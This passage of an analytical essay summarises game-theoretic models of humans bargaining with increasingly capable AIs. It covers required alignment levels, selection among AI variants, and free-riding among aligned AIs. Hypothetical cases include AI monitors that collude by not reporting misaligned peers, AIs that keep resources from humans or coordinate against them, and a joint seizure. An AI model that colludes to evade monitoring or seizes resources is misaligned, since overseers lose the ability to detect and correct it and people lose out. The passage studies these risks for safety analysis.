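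The limit assumes that humans bargain as one group. Mohseni also considers several identical human groups that can each supply what the AI needs. These groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have if bargaining failed, however much the AI depends on what they supply. So competition among AIs helps people most when only the people are organised.

Controlling something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, would protect whoever had it. In one of Mohseni's examples, a group making up 5 percent of the population controls such an input. This group needs no alignment from the AI until independence exceeds 0.92, while everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when independence is 0.5. However, this gap comes from assuming that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

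Humans can also have leverage through the damage they could do if bargaining failed. If human productivity is 5, a fully independent, unaligned AI would be willing to leave humans better off than before only if they could otherwise destroy more than 20 percent of what it could produce. Laws that punish AIs give humans this kind of leverage. Mohseni argues that these laws will stop working if AI output grows much faster than the penalties people can impose, unless another AI enforces the laws or the AIs have their own reasons to obey.

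On Barnett's point about hunter-gatherers, Mohseni agrees that humans lose nothing if an AI can get all it wants without touching what they have. But an AI can make people worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

Once AIs are fully independent, only alignment or the threat of damage can keep humans above their old position. Leaving humans a share of 0.2 reduces the AI's output by 0.2 × capability and gives humans a payoff of 0.63. If humans can't threaten damage, the AI must care about their payoff enough to outweigh the lost output, which requires an alignment of at least 0.76 when capability is 10 and at least 0.97 when it is 100.

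An AI with all the bargaining power would need to be even more aligned, at 0.84 and 0.98, because it would choose the share it liked best rather than any share it could accept. The exact values depend on the units we use for the two payoffs, so we can't infer from them how aligned a real system must be. The increase in required alignment with capability is more informative, though it depends on an assumption about the AI's goals that may not hold.

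### How misaligned variants spread

Alignment may not last, because developers copy, modify and retire AI systems. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share of the resources, while misaligned ones try to keep everything. Monitors catch some of the misaligned variants and take away part of their resources. Developers could also penalize a misaligned variant by retiring it, or customers could by abandoning it.

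expected sanction = chance of detection × fraction of resources lost

Misaligned variants spread if the expected sanction is smaller than the share of resources that aligned variants leave to humans. Suppose that this share is 0.2, the chance of detection is 0.5, and a variant that is caught loses 0.8 of its resources. The expected sanction is then 0.4, so misaligned variants die out because they keep 0.6 of their resources on average, while aligned ones keep 0.8.

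The result can change if the monitors are AIs from the same population and misaligned ones don't report each other. When half the population is misaligned, the chance of detection falls to 0.25 and the expected sanction to 0.2, so both kinds of variant keep 0.8. Half is therefore the tipping point, below which misaligned variants die out and above which they take over. With an initial detection rate of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the tipping point would be only 17 percent.

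Rival AIs can therefore check one another, as the commenter on Hanson's post hoped, but only while enough of them are willing. Byrnes made a similar point in reply to Barnett, arguing that human law works partly because most police officers and judges follow its norms without calculating whether doing so benefits them. We couldn't rely on enforcers from a population in which everyone was looking for ways to gain by cheating. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

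Selection can also be slow. Suppose nobody punishes misaligned variants and they double their resources every year, while aligned ones grow by 80 percent because they keep only 80 percent as much. A misaligned variant that starts with 1 percent of all resources will take about 44 years to reach half. If the growth rates were 10 and 8 percent, it would take about 250 years, leaving much more time to notice and respond.

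Mohseni also simulated a transition in which a population of AIs, most of them highly aligned at the start, becomes steadily more capable and independent. When the mix of variants stayed fixed, average human welfare fell below its pre-AI level three quarters of the way through. With selection, this happened earlier, at 68 percent when selection was slow and 29 percent when it was fast.

### Leaving it to others to care

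An AI that cares about people benefits when any other AI helps them. Help for humans is therefore a *public good* among such AIs, and each would prefer that another provide it. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives something to humans only if every AI that cares more about them has already given all it has.

For example, suppose two AIs each hold half the resources and have a capability of 10, with human productivity still at 5. The first has an alignment of 0.9 and would like humans to have a share of 0.30. The second has an alignment of 0.8 and would be satisfied with 0.14. The first gives humans 0.30, and the second gives nothing because they already have more than 0.14. The first is left with 0.20 and the second with 0.50, so the second can grow faster. Eventually the first can no longer support humans by itself, and their share falls towards 0.14, which is less than the 0.2 they need.

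Both AIs care about people, and the less aligned one meets the minimum of 0.76. Mohseni concludes that every AI with substantial resources has to be sufficiently aligned, and that one well-aligned AI is not enough.

Coordination among AIs could help people in this situation. Two AIs with an alignment of 0.9 would together give humans 0.30 if each considered only its own payoff. If they maximised their combined payoff, they would give 0.44, because each gift would then count for both of them. AIs that don't care about people would instead coordinate to stop bidding against one another for human work.

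### What changes if the AIs are weak optimizers

Mohseni's AIs make exact choices, and the claim that they need almost perfect alignment also assumes that their goals are *insatiable*: as an AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources keeps growing relative to the value humans would get. This assumption fails if human productivity grows as fast as capability. For example, if capability rises from 10 to 100 while human productivity rises from 5 to 50, humans need a share of only 0.02, and the minimum alignment stays at 0.76.

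Mohseni tested over 16,000 combinations of settings. Humans needed an alignment of at least 0.9 in about 42 percent of them when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and in none when it didn't. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show how much the goal matters. The assumption of growing value is a poor fit for an agent that books freight, because its task is limited. It may be a better fit for a company that runs such agents, because the company can start new ones whenever they would make a profit.

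Noisy choice can protect people less as an AI becomes more capable. Suppose a fully independent AI with no alignment sets the human share of resources directly, using the usual formula for noisy choice. If it chose completely at random, humans would get half on average, though that figure depends on how we count the options, as in the earlier examples of random choice. With a rationality parameter of 0.1, they would get 0.42 on average when its capability was 10 but only 0.10 when its capability was 100. The formula multiplies rationality by value, so an AI that can do more with resources keeps them more consistently, even if it is no more rational. By contrast, an AI that left people's property alone out of habit could be safe at any capability.

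Selection among variants doesn't require any of them to optimize. A variant that habitually keeps more resources will grow just as fast as one that keeps them to serve a goal. But if weak optimization makes the variants behave more alike, selection slows down. In the example with doubling every year, if the misaligned variant kept 81 percent of its resources instead of all of them, and the aligned one still kept 80 percent, the misaligned variant would take about 830 years to go from a 1 percent share to half. A sanction slightly larger than the difference of 1 percentage point would be enough to stop it, though monitors might find that difference hard to detect.

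It is also uncertain whether AI systems will grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Companies now decide which models to copy, and they have reason to choose the ones that earn them money. A model that kept resources for its own purposes would usually be a bad product. Selection by companies could still harm people who are neither owners nor customers, since a model that left resources for those people might earn its owner less than one that didn't.

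The most important assumption for a population of weak agents may be that AIs bargain as one party. Together, very capable AIs might produce so much that humans could threaten only a tiny part of it. But people can shut down a single agent among a million and take everything it has, provided the others don't defend it. The law could therefore restrain individual agents long after it could no longer restrain AIs acting together. Weak optimizers would also find it hard to plan and carry out the joint seizure that Byrnes describes.

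Copies are again an exception. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to reproduce because AIs that could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves might no longer have an incentive to keep the peace.

Weak optimization makes trade less reliable at keeping the peace, but it also limits the harm a single agent can do. Agents that plan only a short way ahead don't value a long series of future trades. Noisy agents also make mistakes, and if a mistake started a war once in every 1,000 trades, peace would be worth only about 3,000 to each side, less than the 5,000 from attacking first. But one weak agent can't start a war that would defeat humanity. If it breaks a contract or steals something, courts can deal with it as they deal with people who do the same.

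Bidding for land and energy requires the least of the AIs. An agent can bid for electricity without wanting it for its own sake or having any lasting goal, as long as its work earns enough to pay for what it uses. Its owner has no reason to consider the slight price increase it causes for everyone else, much as a fisher ignores one boat's effect on the fish stock.

Errors in bidding can make matters worse. Suppose a million agents bid for 100,000 servers, each worth $100, and their estimates vary around $100 with a standard deviation of $10. If each agent bids its estimate, the tenth of the agents with the highest estimates get the servers, and the price settles at around $113. A person who knows what a server is worth, and won't pay more, gets none. Owners whose agents keep overpaying will eventually replace them or run out of money, but until then everyone else has to match the price or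 go without.
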